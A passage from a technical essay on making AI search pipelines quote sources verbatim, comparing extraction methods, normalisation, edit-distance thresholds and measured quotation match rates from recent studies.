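In *PaperAsk*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash read scientific papers. They gave the chat versions links to three papers and a claim about each, and asked whether the paper supported the claim. In 12% to 18% of cases, the chat versions gave at least one wrong verdict or left one out. When the researchers supplied the full text directly, the same models failed in 1% to 3% of cases. When asked for the last sentence of a paper's introduction, the systems often returned text from the abstract, which search results tend to show. Some captions the systems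 attributed to a paper came from other web pages about it.

Snippets explain only part of the gap between 12–18% and 1–3%, because the chat versions also searched for pages that nobody had asked for, which may have made their answers worse. In a closer comparison, Wu and colleagues replaced OpenAI's built-in search with separate tools for searching and for fetching full pages. Accuracy at extracting details from papers rose by 13 percentage points for GPT-4o but only 5 for GPT-5, so stronger models seem to depend less on the tools. A quotation pipeline can avoid the problem with snippets by using them only to decide which pages to fetch and keeping them out of the stored text.

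### The saved copy and the live page

We can tell whether the system copied its source correctly by checking each quotation against the saved copy of the page. A fresh download only shows whether the words are still there. If a newspaper corrects the quoted passage an hour after the pipeline reads it, a check against the live page will flag an accurate quotation as a fabrication. Xu and colleagues ran into this problem with weather forecasts in their audit of Google's AI Overviews.

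Repeated requests for the same address can return different text. In *Key Findings for Gemini's URL Context Tool, Gemini-interpreted*, the same developer fetched one YouTube address three times and got 1,288, 1,291 and 1,570 tokens. The developer suspected that the tool was switching between a stored copy and the live page. According to Google Cloud, the tool checks Google's index first and downloads the live page only if the index doesn't have it, and some of the indexed content may be out of date. Anthropic's tool also reuses earlier copies. The returned text can therefore be older than the request, so a pipeline that needs current information can't rely on the request's time stamp alone.

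Different versions of a document cause the same problem. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-5 for the caption of the last table in the conference version of the paper "Attention Is All You Need". That version has three tables, but GPT-5 gave the caption of a fourth, which appears in another version. Checking the caption against a saved copy of the conference version would catch the error, but checking it against whichever version a new search found might not.

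Readers usually can't see the saved copy that quotations are checked against. If the live page has changed, they have to trust that the operator's copy is genuine, unless the operator shows it to them or a public archive such as the Wayback Machine has a copy from around the same date. The quotation may also be accurate but come from text the publisher has since withdrawn. A pipeline can partly address these problems by fetching the page again before answering and flagging any quoted passage that is gone, without treating the quotation as fabricated.

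### Links that jump to a quotation

A text fragment is an addition to a web link that makes the browser scroll to a passage and highlight it. For the example above, it would be `#:~:text=without%20entering%20orbit`, where `%20` stands for a space. The link can give just the first and last words of a long quotation, and it can include neighbouring words to distinguish a passage from others with the same wording. Recent versions of Chrome, Firefox and Safari support these links, although the specification, *URL Fragment Text Directives* from the Web Platform Incubator Community Group, is still a draft.

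The browser searches the live page, not the stored text, so the link can fail even when the quotation passed its check. This happens if the publisher has edited the sentence, the text is behind a paywall, or the cleaner joined words from separate blocks on the page. If a phrase occurs twice, the link may highlight the wrong occurrence because the browser takes the first match. When the browser finds no match, it usually opens the page at the top without an error message, so the reader can't tell whether the page changed or the quotation was made up. The answer should therefore show the quotation and the date of the saved copy next to the link.

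## Selecting the passages to quote

The cleaned page is stored as numbered blocks of text, and the page reader has to pick out the passages that bear on the question. A model can copy those passages word for word, or it can output only the block numbers and let a program do the copying. A small classifier can also mark each word of the page as relevant or not. Finally, a model can write the quotations while software blocks any word that departs from the page.

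### One page, three extracts

Take this invented page and the question "Will Artemis II orbit the Moon?"

```
[1] Artemis II to loop around the Moon
[2] The mission will carry four astronauts on a flight of about ten days.
[3] The spacecraft will pass behind the Moon once, without entering orbit. The Moon's gravity will then bend its path back towards Earth.
[4] Subscribe for $1 a week
[5] NASA plans a landing for a later mission.
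```

The first three methods might give these results:

| Method | What the model outputs | What the pipeline receives |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The passage itself | "The spacecraft will pass behind the Moon once without entering orbit." |
| Block numbers | [3,3] | "The spacecraft will pass behind the Moon once, without entering orbit. The Moon's gravity will then bend its path back towards Earth." |
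| Word classifier | A score for every word on the page | "pass behind the Moon once, without entering orbit" |

The copied version reads well, but it is missing the comma after "once", so it would fail an exact comparison with the stored text. The passage selected by block number includes a second sentence that isn't needed to answer the question. The classifier's extract is the shortest, but a reader can't tell from it what will pass behind the Moon.

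Researchers usually score such extracts against passages that people have marked as relevant:

precision = (extracted words that people marked) ÷ (all extracted words)

recall = (extracted words that people marked) ÷ (all words that people marked)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Suppose an annotator marked the first sentence of block 3, which has 11 words, as the passage to quote. The classifier extracted eight of those words and no others, so it has 100% precision, 73% recall and an F1 of 84%. Returning the whole 22-word block would give 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 67%. The miscopied sentence scores 100% on all three measures if the scoring ignores punctuation. F1 therefore measures whether a method chose the right passage, and a pipeline still needs a separate check that the wording is exact.

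### Telling a model to copy

Several open research agents rely on copying. The OPPO AI Agent Team (2026), in *Search More, Think Less*, published the prompt for one of them. When the agent opens a page, it specifies what it wants to find out. A crawler fetches the page, and a separate model, DeepSeek-V3.2, condenses it into an object with three labelled fields. For the invented page, the object might be:

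```json
{
  "rationale": "Block 3 describes the path around the Moon.",
  "evidence": "The spacecraft will pass behind the Moon once without entering orbit.",
  "summary": "Artemis II will loop around the Moon but not orbit it."
}
```

The rationale explains why the passage matters, the evidence should keep the original wording, and the summary paraphrases the evidence. The model generates the evidence before the summary, so the quotation can shape the summary. *G-ReAct* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three fields in a newer agent from Xiaomi.

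The format resembles quotation but does not guarantee verbatim text. OPPO's prompt tells the model to preserve the original wording "as much as possible", and the evidence field may contain "minimally edited passages". A model that drops a comma, corrects a typo or silently joins two sentences that are far apart has arguably followed these instructions. "Minimally edited" could even cover replacing "the spacecraft" with "Artemis II", which helps the reader but means the text is no longer a quotation.

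Stricter instructions would help. A developer could ask for a list with one unbroken passage per item, forbid corrections, and require an empty list when the page has nothing relevant. The model could still make mistakes, so a program would have to compare every item with the stored text.

The three-field format also adds a small technical problem. Quotation marks and line breaks inside a field need escape codes, and one missing code can make the whole object unreadable. The program then has to call the model again or discard the page.

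Copying is slow because the model has to generate every word. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, a general model with four billion parameters, generated an average of 1,570 tokens per page when it copied out the main content. IndexLM, which only lists block numbers, averaged 25.

One way to handle inexact copies is to use them only to find the original passage. Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026) did this in *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* when extracting facts from Slovak judgments for legal research. A model copies out the words that support each fact. The pipeline then aligns the copy with the judgment and puts numbered tags around the matching passage, and later stages refer to the tag.

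Alignment becomes ambiguous when the same words occur more than once. In one example, a driver is stopped and then takes two breath tests, and the date 24 October 2021 appears three times. If the model copies only the date, it is unclear whether the date refers to the drive or one of the tests. The page reader can avoid this by copying enough neighbouring words to make the passage unique.

### Outputting only numbers

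If the model outputs positions and a program inserts the text, the model can't miscopy it. But Knap and colleagues note that small differences in spacing, punctuation or counting can cause errors when language models generate character positions. Numbered labels in front of each block or sentence avoid this, because the model only has to repeat a number it can see.

IndexLM receives the page's address and title, the question, and the numbered blocks. It returns a list of block ranges, such as [41,41] and [47,47], or "NA" if nothing on the page is relevant. A program splits pages that are too long for the model, runs the model on each part and merges the ranges. It then copies the chosen blocks from the page in their original order.

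Chen and colleagues show this with a page from Sky Sports. The question is what a football statistics body voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. The page has more than 120 blocks, most of them menus, other stories and quotations about a different subject. The method selects two blocks that identify the father as Peter Schmeichel. Neither mentions the vote, so the pipeline has to find that on another page. A page reader that returned only complete answers would have discarded this page and lost the evidence of who the father is.

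To train IndexLM, the researchers had a much larger model, DeepSeek V3.1, label each training page five times. They counted a block as relevant if the larger model chose it in at least three of the five runs. On the Wikipedia pages described earlier, IndexLM compared as follows with models that write out the text:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Seconds per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReaderLM-v2, which writes out the text | 9% | 60% | 13% | 97.5 |
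| Qwen3-4B, told to write out the text | 28% | 32% | 27% | 11.0 |
| IndexLM, 0.6 billion parameters | 33% | 37% | 29% | 1.4 |
| IndexLM, 4 billion parameters | 37% | 40% | 32% | 3.4 |

(The figures are averages over pages, so the F1 column doesn't follow exactly from the other two.)

IndexLM was faster and somewhat more accurate, but the gain in accuracy came from its training. Without that training, Qwen3-4B had an F1 of 26% on this task when it output block numbers, about the same as when it wrote the text out. Switching to numbers did help on the easier task of finding a page's main content, raising F1 from 72% to 82%. For answering a question, the main gains from numbering are therefore speed and exact wording.

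All these scores are low, probably in part because IndexLM has to select whole blocks. To include one sentence from a long paragraph, it must take the whole paragraph. This lowers precision but does not explain a recall of 40%.

The typical failure is that the model outputs the wrong block number. If it outputs [4,4] for the invented page, the pipeline receives "Subscribe for $1 a week", which matches the stored text exactly. A program can reject a number that doesn't exist, but it can't detect that block 4 is irrelevant.

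### Numbered sentences and citation features

Numbering sentences instead of blocks lets a model select passages more precisely. In *LongCite*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) numbered every sentence of a long document and trained two models to follow each statement in an answer with sentence ranges such as [8-9]. Earlier systems had mostly cited fixed chunks, which often began or ended mid-sentence.

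The researchers tested this on 1,000 questions in English and Chinese. GPT-4o, then a leading model, cited passages averaging 220 tokens, or about six sentences. The smaller of the trained models, with eight billion parameters, averaged 85 tokens. It also had the better citation F1, which combines citation recall and citation precision, at 72% against 66%. (The scoring gave half marks for partial support.)

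Most of the models that weren't trained to cite answered less correctly when they had to cite as they answered. GPT-4o's correctness score fell from 78 to 69 when it had to cite sentences, though Claude 3 Sonnet's barely changed. The trained eight-billion-parameter model scored 72 with citations, compared with 68 in ordinary question answering. These models are now old, so the loss may differ in size for current ones, but developers should still check for it.

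LongCite quotes precisely, but its models write each statement before the numbers of the sentences that support it. The researchers built the training examples in the same order, taking a finished answer and then searching the document for supporting sentences. *SelfCite* (2025) kept the format and started from the same eight-billion-parameter model. One of its methods generates ten candidate sets of sentence numbers and keeps the best.

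Anthropic's Citations feature is a ready-made version of this method. It can split documents into sentences itself or accept blocks that the developer has already cut, so a web-search pipeline can send its stored text in blocks and look up the block numbers it gets back. The feature numbers blocks from zero and marks the end of a range with the number of the first block after it, so it would report block 3 of the invented page as running from 2 to 3.

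Anthropic doesn't charge for the text the feature quotes, either as output or as input if the developer sends it back later in the conversation. The sentence splitting and extra instructions slightly increase the input. In its own tests, Anthropic found that the feature gave citations with higher recall and precision than prompts did. The feature also saves developers the work of building their own citation system. According to Anthropic, Thomson Reuters had first built one for a legal assistant and found it hard to build and maintain.

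Claude may give few citations or none if the prompt demands only JSON, the format of the three-field object above. Anthropic recommends asking for one line per field and having a program convert the lines to JSON. Claude also can't cite text in the separate fields for a document's title and background, so a developer who wants it to quote a headline or publication date has to include that text in the document itself.

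### Marking each word

A classifier takes the question and the passage together and scores each token for how likely it is to belong to the evidence, without writing any text itself. A program then keeps the tokens that score above a cut-off. In the invented page, the tokens in "without entering orbit" might score 0.6, those in "pass behind the Moon once" 0.3, and all others 0.1. A cut-off of 0.2 would keep both phrases, and a cut-off of 0.5 would keep only the first.

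In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) trained such a classifier to find answers in research papers on language technology. The classifier is part of the group's open-source system, VerbatimRAG, which searches a collection of documents and returns only passages copied from them. It has 150 million parameters, compared with billions in a large language model. They trained it on about 21,000 pairs of queries and passages that a larger model, Qwen 3.6 35B, had labelled.

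Selecting text word by word tends to leave short fragments and small gaps, so the program drops any piece shorter than 10 characters and joins two pieces when the gap between them is at most 20 characters. The joined piece includes the words in the gap, so it is still an unbroken quotation.

For the test, the researchers took 20 queries and the five passages that the system's search returned for each. They read all 100 passages and marked the relevant parts themselves. They found something relevant in 47 of the passages.

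| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 150 million parameters | 65.4% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
| GLM-5, the large model with the highest F1 | 44.5% | 53.8% | 48.7% |
| Mistral Small, default prompt | 40.4% | 56.0% | 46.9% |
| Mistral Small, prompt favouring whole paragraphs | 34.2% | 73.0% | 46.6% |
| Zilliz Semantic Highlight, an existing classifier | 47.0% | 22.1% | 30.1% |

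The new classifier scored highest and took about half a second per passage on an ordinary processor. It outscored the model that labelled its training data, which reached at most 46.7%. But a five-point lead on 20 queries is weak evidence that it would do best on other tests, and this test used the same kind of papers it was trained on. A version trained on a wider range of material scored 46.3%.

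The classifier's main strength was extracting nothing from irrelevant passages. It extracted no text from 60 of the 100 passages, compared with only 35 for Mistral Small with the paragraph prompt. Since 53 passages were irrelevant, Mistral must have extracted text from at least 18 irrelevant ones. One query was about how many training examples remained after downsampling (discarding some of the data) in a study of hate speech detection. Search returned a passage with many figures about a hate speech dataset but nothing about downsampling. The classifier extracted nothing, but four of the other models extracted text about dataset sizes or merged labels. A writer could easily have used those figures to give a wrong answer accompanied by a genuine quotation.

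The recall is more worrying. The classifier missed more than half of the words the researchers had marked, and it captured at least half of the text in only 33 of the 78 marked passages. By the same arithmetic as for Mistral, it found nothing in at least seven of the 47 relevant passages. Some of the loss will be harmless, because the missing words may only surround the key fact or another page may repeat it. But a missing exception or date can make the answer wrong. Raising the cut-off lowers recall further, and the researchers had already chosen the lowest of the four values they report.

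Recski and colleagues describe the system as free of hallucination. This is true only in the sense that it can't fabricate text. Its quotations match the team's converted copy of each paper, in which placeholders replace some formulas and figures.

### Restricting what the model can write

A language model generates text by scoring every possible next token and picking one, usually among the highest-scoring. Before each pick, software can rule out tokens. To guarantee that a quotation is verbatim, the software allows only tokens that continue some passage in the stored text once the model opens a quotation mark. If the stored text has a comma and then "without" after "The spacecraft will pass behind the Moon once", the model can add the comma or close the quotation, but it can't skip the comma and write "without".

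If the software is correct, every quotation produced this way appears on the page. The model can still choose a useless passage, stop too early, or begin a quotation that the page doesn't continue as the model would. For example, it might write "The spacecraft will" and would next write "not enter orbit", but the page has only "pass" after those first words. The software then rules out "not", and the model has to write "pass" or stop. Yeginbergen and colleagues first tried to fix inexact quotations with a restriction of this kind, with mixed results.

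Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, measured how much such a restriction helps. They asked three small models, with four to eight billion parameters, to reproduce random strings and passages from contracts, scientific papers and computer code. An output counted only if it matched the target exactly, so a correct copy followed by an extra sentence failed. On average, the models succeeded in 51.9% of cases without the restriction and 51.6% with it.

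The restriction didn't help because it doesn't show a model where the requested passage begins and ends. Results also varied by task. The success rate rose from 77% to 89% on code but fell from 14% to zero on contracts. The contract task required models to put the clauses inside JSON, where the special codes for quotation marks and line breaks probably made the output differ from the source. The software would then have blocked correct text.

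The researchers' alternative, CopyGen, steers the model instead of forbidding tokens outright. It first checks whether the model's latest words match a passage in the source. If enough of them do, a small added component decides whether to start copying and predicts how many tokens to copy. CopyGen then runs the proposed tokens through the model one by one and calculates a margin for each:

margin = score of the next token in the source − highest score of any other token

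A large positive margin means the model is very likely to keep copying. Zhang and colleagues found that most copying errors happened where the margin was close to zero. In one case, a model reproducing a random key wrote "Ipv" for "IPv" because the margin fell just below zero at the capital P. In another, a model copied only the first sentence of a two-sentence laboratory procedure. CopyGen adds a learned correction to each margin and keeps copying as long as the total is above zero.

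CopyGen raised the success rate from 51.9% to 70.3%. It also made generation about 15 times faster, or about six times faster in software already optimised for speed, because the program can accept many tokens at once. Training the models on the task raised the success rate more, to 91.3% without CopyGen and 95.2% with it.

CopyGen, however, does not guarantee exact copying, because when the model accepts none of the proposed tokens, it goes back to generating them one at a time and can depart from the source. The pipeline therefore still has to check each quotation. Both kinds of control also need access to the model's internal scores, which is simple with a downloadable model but rarely possible in full through a commercial service.

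### How much to take

None of the four methods determines how long an extract should be. The right length can vary greatly, even between two passages that ACL-Verbatim gives for the same query, about when a parsing algorithm treats two sequences as equivalent. In one passage, the researchers marked only a 92-character sentence about merging "equivalent states", or 2% of about 4,700 characters. In the other, they marked 1,447 of 1,902 characters, or 76%.

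A fixed quota would fail on both passages. If the page reader always returned a fifth of each passage, it would return about 940 characters from the first, ten times what the researchers marked, and 380 from the second, barely a quarter of what they marked.

People also disagree about what is relevant. The query came from a 1991 paper that the search didn't return, so the researchers had to judge whether passages from four other papers would have helped someone who typed it. They specialise in language technology but concede that a reliable judgement might need an expert in parsing. They could measure agreement between annotators only to a limited extent. Some of the "errors" in the scores above may therefore be reasonable choices that differ from theirs.

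A clearer request reduces the disagreement. Knap and colleagues tested a model on 200 descriptions of drink- and drug-driving, first with their initial definitions of each fact and then with revised ones. The share of extracts that overlapped sufficiently with the correct passage rose from 55% to 64%. For a web-search pipeline, this suggests giving the page reader a specific question, such as "Will Artemis II enter orbit around the Moon?", instead of a topic such as "Artemis II trajectory".

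The best length for an extract also depends on whether it is worse to miss relevant text or to include irrelevant text. The prompt that favoured whole paragraphs raised Mistral's recall from 56% to 73% and lowered its precision from 40% to 34%. That is probably worthwhile when the writer sees only the extracts, because it can ignore an irrelevant sentence but can't recover a missing one. It becomes less worthwhile with more pages, since irrelevant text fills the writer's input and can mislead it.

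A sensible compromise is to select whole sentences and add a neighbouring sentence where one is needed for context, for example to show what "it" or "the spacecraft" refers to. IndexLM's prompt similarly requires each extract to express a complete thought, without taking a whole paragraph when one line is enough.

Numbered sentences or short blocks seem the best default for most pipelines. They guarantee exact wording, work with almost any model and take little compute to generate. A classifier makes more sense where a pipeline reads so many pages that even a small language model is too slow, provided the pipeline can tolerate the classifier's omissions.

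| Method | Input | Output | Guarantee | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model copies passages | Question and page text | Passages, often with a rationale and summary | None until a program checks the wording | High, since the model generates every word | Small changes in wording, or sentences joined without a mark |
| Model outputs numbers | Question and numbered blocks or sentences | Ranges of numbers, which a program turns into text | Exact wording, if the numbers exist | Low, often a few dozen tokens | A wrong number, or a long block for one useful sentence |
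| Classifier marks words | Question and page text | A score per token, which a program turns into passages | Exact wording | Very low to run, but needs training data | Missed evidence and clipped sentences |
| Software restricts generation | Question, page text and access to the model's token scores | Passages inside quotation marks | Exact wording under a strict restriction, none under CopyGen | Extra software, and usually a model the developer runs | Starting or stopping in the wrong place |

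## Checking that a quotation occurs in the source

If the page reader types out its quotations, a program has to compare each one with the stored text before the writer sees it. If software inserts the quoted text instead, the pipeline can skip this check here, but it needs one later if the writer retypes the quotations in the answer.

The check sounds like a job for the search function in any text editor. But models make small copying errors and stored text has flaws of its own, so a plain search rejects many quotations that a person would accept. A more practical program starts with a strict comparison and loosens it in steps:

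```
normalise the quotation and the stored text
if the quotation occurs in the text:
    accept it
if the quotation has marked omissions:
    accept it if every piece occurs, in order
find the passage most similar to the quotation
if the similarity reaches the threshold:
    replace the quotation with that passage
otherwise:
    ask the page reader again, then drop the quotation
```

The program should search only the page cited for the quotation. If it searches everything the pipeline has fetched, a genuine quotation linked to the wrong page will pass.

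### Normalising both texts

Normalising two texts means converting them to a common form so that differences in typography don't affect the comparison. The program straightens curly quotation marks, turns every kind of dash into a hyphen, reduces runs of spaces and line breaks to one space, and changes capitals to lower case. It also rejoins words that a PDF split across two lines and separates ligatures, single characters that stand for two letters, such as "ﬁ".

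*ResearchQA* (2026), a test of how well models answer questions about scientific papers, needed normalisation because PDF extraction regularly made accurate quotations fail an exact search. If a quotation still doesn't match after normalisation, the test's program removes every space from both texts and searches again. This lets it match quotations even when the PDF text has a stray space inside a word.

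Each of these conversions also loses information. Converting to lower case makes "US" and "us" the same. One standard way of simplifying special characters turns 10² into 102, and deleting punctuation turns 1.5 into 15. Removing spaces turns "not able" into "notable".

The program can largely avoid this danger by using the normalised text only to find the passage. It can record where each normalised character came from, then copy the passage from the original stored text and send that to the writer. The writer then receives "1.5" even if the page reader typed "15".

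### Marked omissions

Models, like people, often leave words out of a quotation and mark the gap with an ellipsis. To check such a quotation, the program splits it at each ellipsis and searches for the pieces in turn, starting each search where the previous piece ended. If the pieces could match in any order, a quotation that rearranged the page's phrases into a new sentence would pass the check. In their clinical study, Zhang and colleagues count a quotation as verbatim if it matches exactly, matches after normalisation, or has an ellipsis in the middle.

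Omissions are riskier than they look. Take this invented sentence, which is 104 characters long:

> NASA said the Artemis II spacecraft will not enter orbit around the Moon before it swings back to Earth.

If a source says that the Artemis II spacecraft will not enter orbit around the Moon, a model could quote it as "the Artemis II spacecraft will ... enter orbit around the Moon". A program that checks only whether both pieces occur in the source in the right order accepts this quotation, even though it reverses the meaning.

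Limiting the gap's length wouldn't help, since only one word is missing. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses whether a research paper's ideas are new, has a very generous limit anyway, treating matched fragments as close together if the gaps between them are no longer than 300 tokens. It seems safer for the program to restore the missing words when the gap is short and split the quotation in two when the gap is long.

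### Approximate matching

If the exact searches fail, the program can look for the passage that most resembles the quotation. The usual measure is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), which applies it to the titles of references, converts it to a similarity score:

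similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

The program calculates this for stretches of the page about as long as the quotation and keeps the best result. The simplest method fills in a table with a row for each character of the quotation and a column for each character of the page. For a 104-character quotation and a 30,000-character article, the table has about three million cells, which an ordinary computer can fill in a fraction of a second.

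Designers then choose a similarity threshold. *mimeo* (2026), a system that turns experts' public material into instructions for AI agents, accepts a similarity of 0.82 or more. *Source-preserving alignment for robust evidence localization in scientific PDFS* (2026) uses 0.8.

If the page reader quotes the invented NASA sentence but leaves out "not ", it deletes four characters, counting the space, so the similarity is 1 − 4/104, or 96%. Both systems would accept the quotation, and so would one with a stricter 90% threshold, although the quotation now means that the spacecraft will enter orbit.

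Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, as some other changes to the same sentence show:

| Difference between quotation and source | Edits | Similarity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Artemis II" becomes "Artemis I" | 1 | 99.0% | Wrong flight |
| The source splits "spacecraft" with a hyphen and a line break | 2 | 98.1% | Unchanged |
| The quotation omits "not " | 4 | 96.2% | Reversed |
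| "will not" becomes "won't" | 5 | 95.2% | Unchanged |

No threshold can accept the two harmless differences and reject the two harmful ones. Normalisation would remove the line-break difference but not the contraction. Leading models do make this change when asked for verbatim text, according to *TimeStampEval* (2025), a study of how to find quotations in machine-made transcripts.

Edit distance counts changed characters, regardless of how much they affect the meaning. This makes errors in numbers, negations and names especially easy to miss, because they can involve as few as one to four characters, such as the one letter that separates "million" from "billion". Errors are even easier to miss in long quotations, where each character counts for less. Leaving "not" out of a 400-character quotation lowers its similarity to the source by only one percentage point.

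A designer could reject any approximate match in which the differing words include a digit, a negation or a capitalised name. This rule would catch both harmful changes in the table, but it would miss "may" substituted for "will", or "after" for "before". It is more reliable to use the match only to locate the passage, as Knap and colleagues did, and replace the quotation with the text of the page. This restores the missing "not", and the threshold no longer has to separate good copies from bad ones.

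Replacing the quotation doesn't correct any summary the page reader also wrote. The summary may still include the claim that the spacecraft will enter orbit, so the pipeline should discard it or have the model rewrite it. The most similar passage can also be the wrong one, for instance when a page has nearly identical sentences about Artemis I and Artemis II. If two different passages score almost equally well, the program should treat the search as a failure.

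Very short quotations should have to match exactly, because a few characters will resemble something on almost any page. The PDF system tries approximate matching only on quotations of at least five tokens. *mimeo* accepts quotations of fewer than 20 characters without checking them, on the grounds that short strings are hard to match reliably. But an exact search works on short strings, and skipping it means that a quotation such as "will enter orbit", which has 16 characters, goes unchecked.

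Comparing a quotation with the source by meaning would be worse than any of these methods. *ResearchQA* rejected embeddings because an invented quotation on the right topic would be similar enough to real passages in the paper to pass.

### Choosing a threshold

*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) used a program to check by title whether the references that models cited were real, and people then reviewed the program's verdicts on 115 of them. At a matching threshold of 80%, the program accepted 24 invented references and rejected one real one. At 90%, it accepted 8 invented references and rejected 3 real ones. At 95%, it was no more accurate overall because it rejected more real references, often over a subtitle or a formatting difference.

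These were titles, and the best threshold for quotations may differ, because a title with a small error still identifies the right paper, but a small error in a quotation may make it false. If the program replaces the model's wording with the source's after an approximate match, a threshold that is slightly too low mostly risks picking an irrelevant passage. If it keeps the model's wording, the same threshold can let through a false quotation.

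Thresholds also don't carry over from one formula to another. A function in Python's standard library doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the combined length of both texts, so the sentence without "not" scores 2 × 100 ÷ 204, or 98%, instead of 96%.

*Models for minimalist RAG* (2026), a study of small models that answer from retrieved passages, uses labels that can mislead. Its program applies the Python formula to the quotation and the whole passage, and labels any score of at least 0.8 "exact". A passage copied in full except for one "not" would be labelled "exact". However, a perfect 100-character quotation from a 1,000-character passage would score about 0.18 and be labelled "inaccurate".

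### When no passage is close enough

The pipeline can send a failed quotation back to the page reader, tell it that the words are not on the page, and ask for another. This requires an extra call to the model, which may return a different, less relevant sentence. One or two attempts seem enough.

After that, the program should drop the quotation. *mimeo* does this without a second attempt and records what it removed in an audit file. The file is useful because a sudden rise in failures often points to a fault in the program, such as the cleaner garbling a page, rather than a worse model.

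Rejecting every claim whose quotation doesn't appear in the source can remove many claims. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction across Tropical Plants* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that reads short Chinese descriptions of about 410,000 species and records traits such as adult size or toxicity, with a quotation for each. A filter rejected any trait whose quotation did not appear exactly in the description. It removed 1.03 million candidates, about 15% of those for which the model proposed a value.

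Wang's database lists these rejections as hallucinations, but the text of the study describes them as unsupported by the evidence. The second description is more accurate, because a quotation that fails to match may have been invented, copied carelessly or just formatted differently.

### How often quotations match

Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) break down such failures in detail in *VETSCORE*. They gave six models 67 questions based on real queries from vets, with up to ten scientific articles per question. The models had to support each claim with excerpts and give the line numbers. The 402 answers contained an average of about 31 excerpts each.

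The table shows the share of excerpts that match as the rule becomes looser. A program applied the rules in the first two columns. For the other two columns, Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted the unmatched excerpts into formatting differences, faithful paraphrases and fabrications, and its labels agreed with a person's in 89 of 100 cases.

| Model | Exact, on the cited lines | Omissions allowed | Formatting differences also allowed | Faithful paraphrases also allowed |
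|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5% | 87.3% | 96.6% | 99.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 84.4% | 84.7% | 93.8% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 92.6% | 96.5% | 99.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4% | 79.6% | 91.0% | 98.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5% | 45.6% | 62.1% | 85.5% |

(Claude's rate falls slightly in the second column, so the looser program must have rejected some excerpts that the strict one accepted.)

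GPT-5.4 looks much worse than Gemini under the exact rule, but most of the gap disappears once the program allows ellipses. For five of the six models, fewer than 2% of excerpts were neither copies nor faithful paraphrases, so the exact rule greatly overstates how much these five models fabricate. The exception, Mistral Small 4, fabricated more than 14% of its excerpts and paraphrased another 23%.

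Even a low rate of bad excerpts adds up in long answers. GPT-5.4 gave about 52 excerpts per answer, so a rate of 0.7% means roughly one bad excerpt in every three answers.

Page readers are often small models, and these tend to copy less accurately:

- Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, had a model with 1.7 billion parameters extract safety information from 300 accident reports. Only 54% of its evidence was verbatim when every prompt contained the same four worked examples, and 59% when the examples came from similar reports.
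- Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025), in *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, asked older models to copy evidence from 186 Czech and Slovak texts. The worst, Mixtral 8x7B, gave invalid output for 62% of them, while Qwen2.5 72B did best.

In Zhang and colleagues' clinical test, too, 69% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations passed, compared with 100% of Claude Opus 5's. But model size is only a rough guide to performance. Jarolím and colleagues found that a model with eight billion parameters did about as well as DeepSeek-R1, which has 685 billion.

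### What 5.4 million quotations show

Wang's species project has by far the largest sample. After the filter had run, a database query searched for each of the 5,427,588 saved quotations in its species description and found 90.1% of them word for word.

The other 9.9% didn't match, although every saved quotation was supposed to have passed an exact check already. Wang attributes much of this to the query, which didn't search a separate field of summary facts where about 246,000 of the quotations came from. The database also stored each quotation mark in the descriptions with a backslash in front of it, so any quotation that contained one failed to match. One trait, a species' status under an international treaty on wildlife trade, accounted for 37% of the misses. Without that trait, the match rate is 93.5%.

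The summary facts field can account for at most 46% of the misses. At least 290,000 others come from the backslashes or other causes, and some of these may be real copying errors. Still, a project that treated every miss as a fabrication would have deleted much genuine evidence.

These quotations were also easy to copy because they were short, averaging 17 Chinese characters. Each extra word is another chance for a copying error. If a model miscopies one word in 200, about 90% of its 20-word quotations will be exact, but only 82% of its 40-word quotations.

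Another language model wrote the species descriptions. A match shows that the quotation is in the description, but the description may be wrong.

### Can training improve copying?

Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, tested this with contracts. They gave a nine-billion-parameter model a contract and a statement about it, and asked it to decide whether the contract supported the statement, contradicted it or didn't mention it, and to quote its evidence. The test covered 1,188 pairs of contracts and statements for which people had marked the relevant passages. A pair counted as verbatim only if every quotation in the model's answer occurred word for word in the contract.

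Before training, the model managed this for 59.7% of pairs. One version was trained on generated answers that had the correct verdict, with preference given to those whose quotations matched the contract, and it reached 70.1%. Another version, trained only on the verdicts, without quotations, reached 72.9%.

The difference between the two versions is too small to mean much, because each was trained only once. But the second result is strange if copying is a skill that a model has to practise. The researchers suggest that the model could already find evidence and that training on verdicts brought this ability out.

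Training models directly on exact copying, as in *When Copying Is Hard*, seems to help more, but the models in that study didn't have to find the text they reproduced.

Most of the failures in the contract test were near misses. For each version of the model, the researchers found all but three or four quotations under a loose rule that required 60% of a quotation's main words to occur in one stretch of the contract. A near miss can still be harmful, because this rule would accept a quotation that left out the word "not".

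Nayakanti and colleagues also tested larger models without training them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's quotations were all verbatim for 70.9% of pairs, compared with 48.7% for GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 had the most accurate verdicts of any untrained model. A developer who picks a page reader for its accuracy may get one that quotes inaccurately. Even the better of the two trained versions failed to quote verbatim on more than a quarter of pairs, so quotations from trained models still need to be checked.

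### Two failures in print

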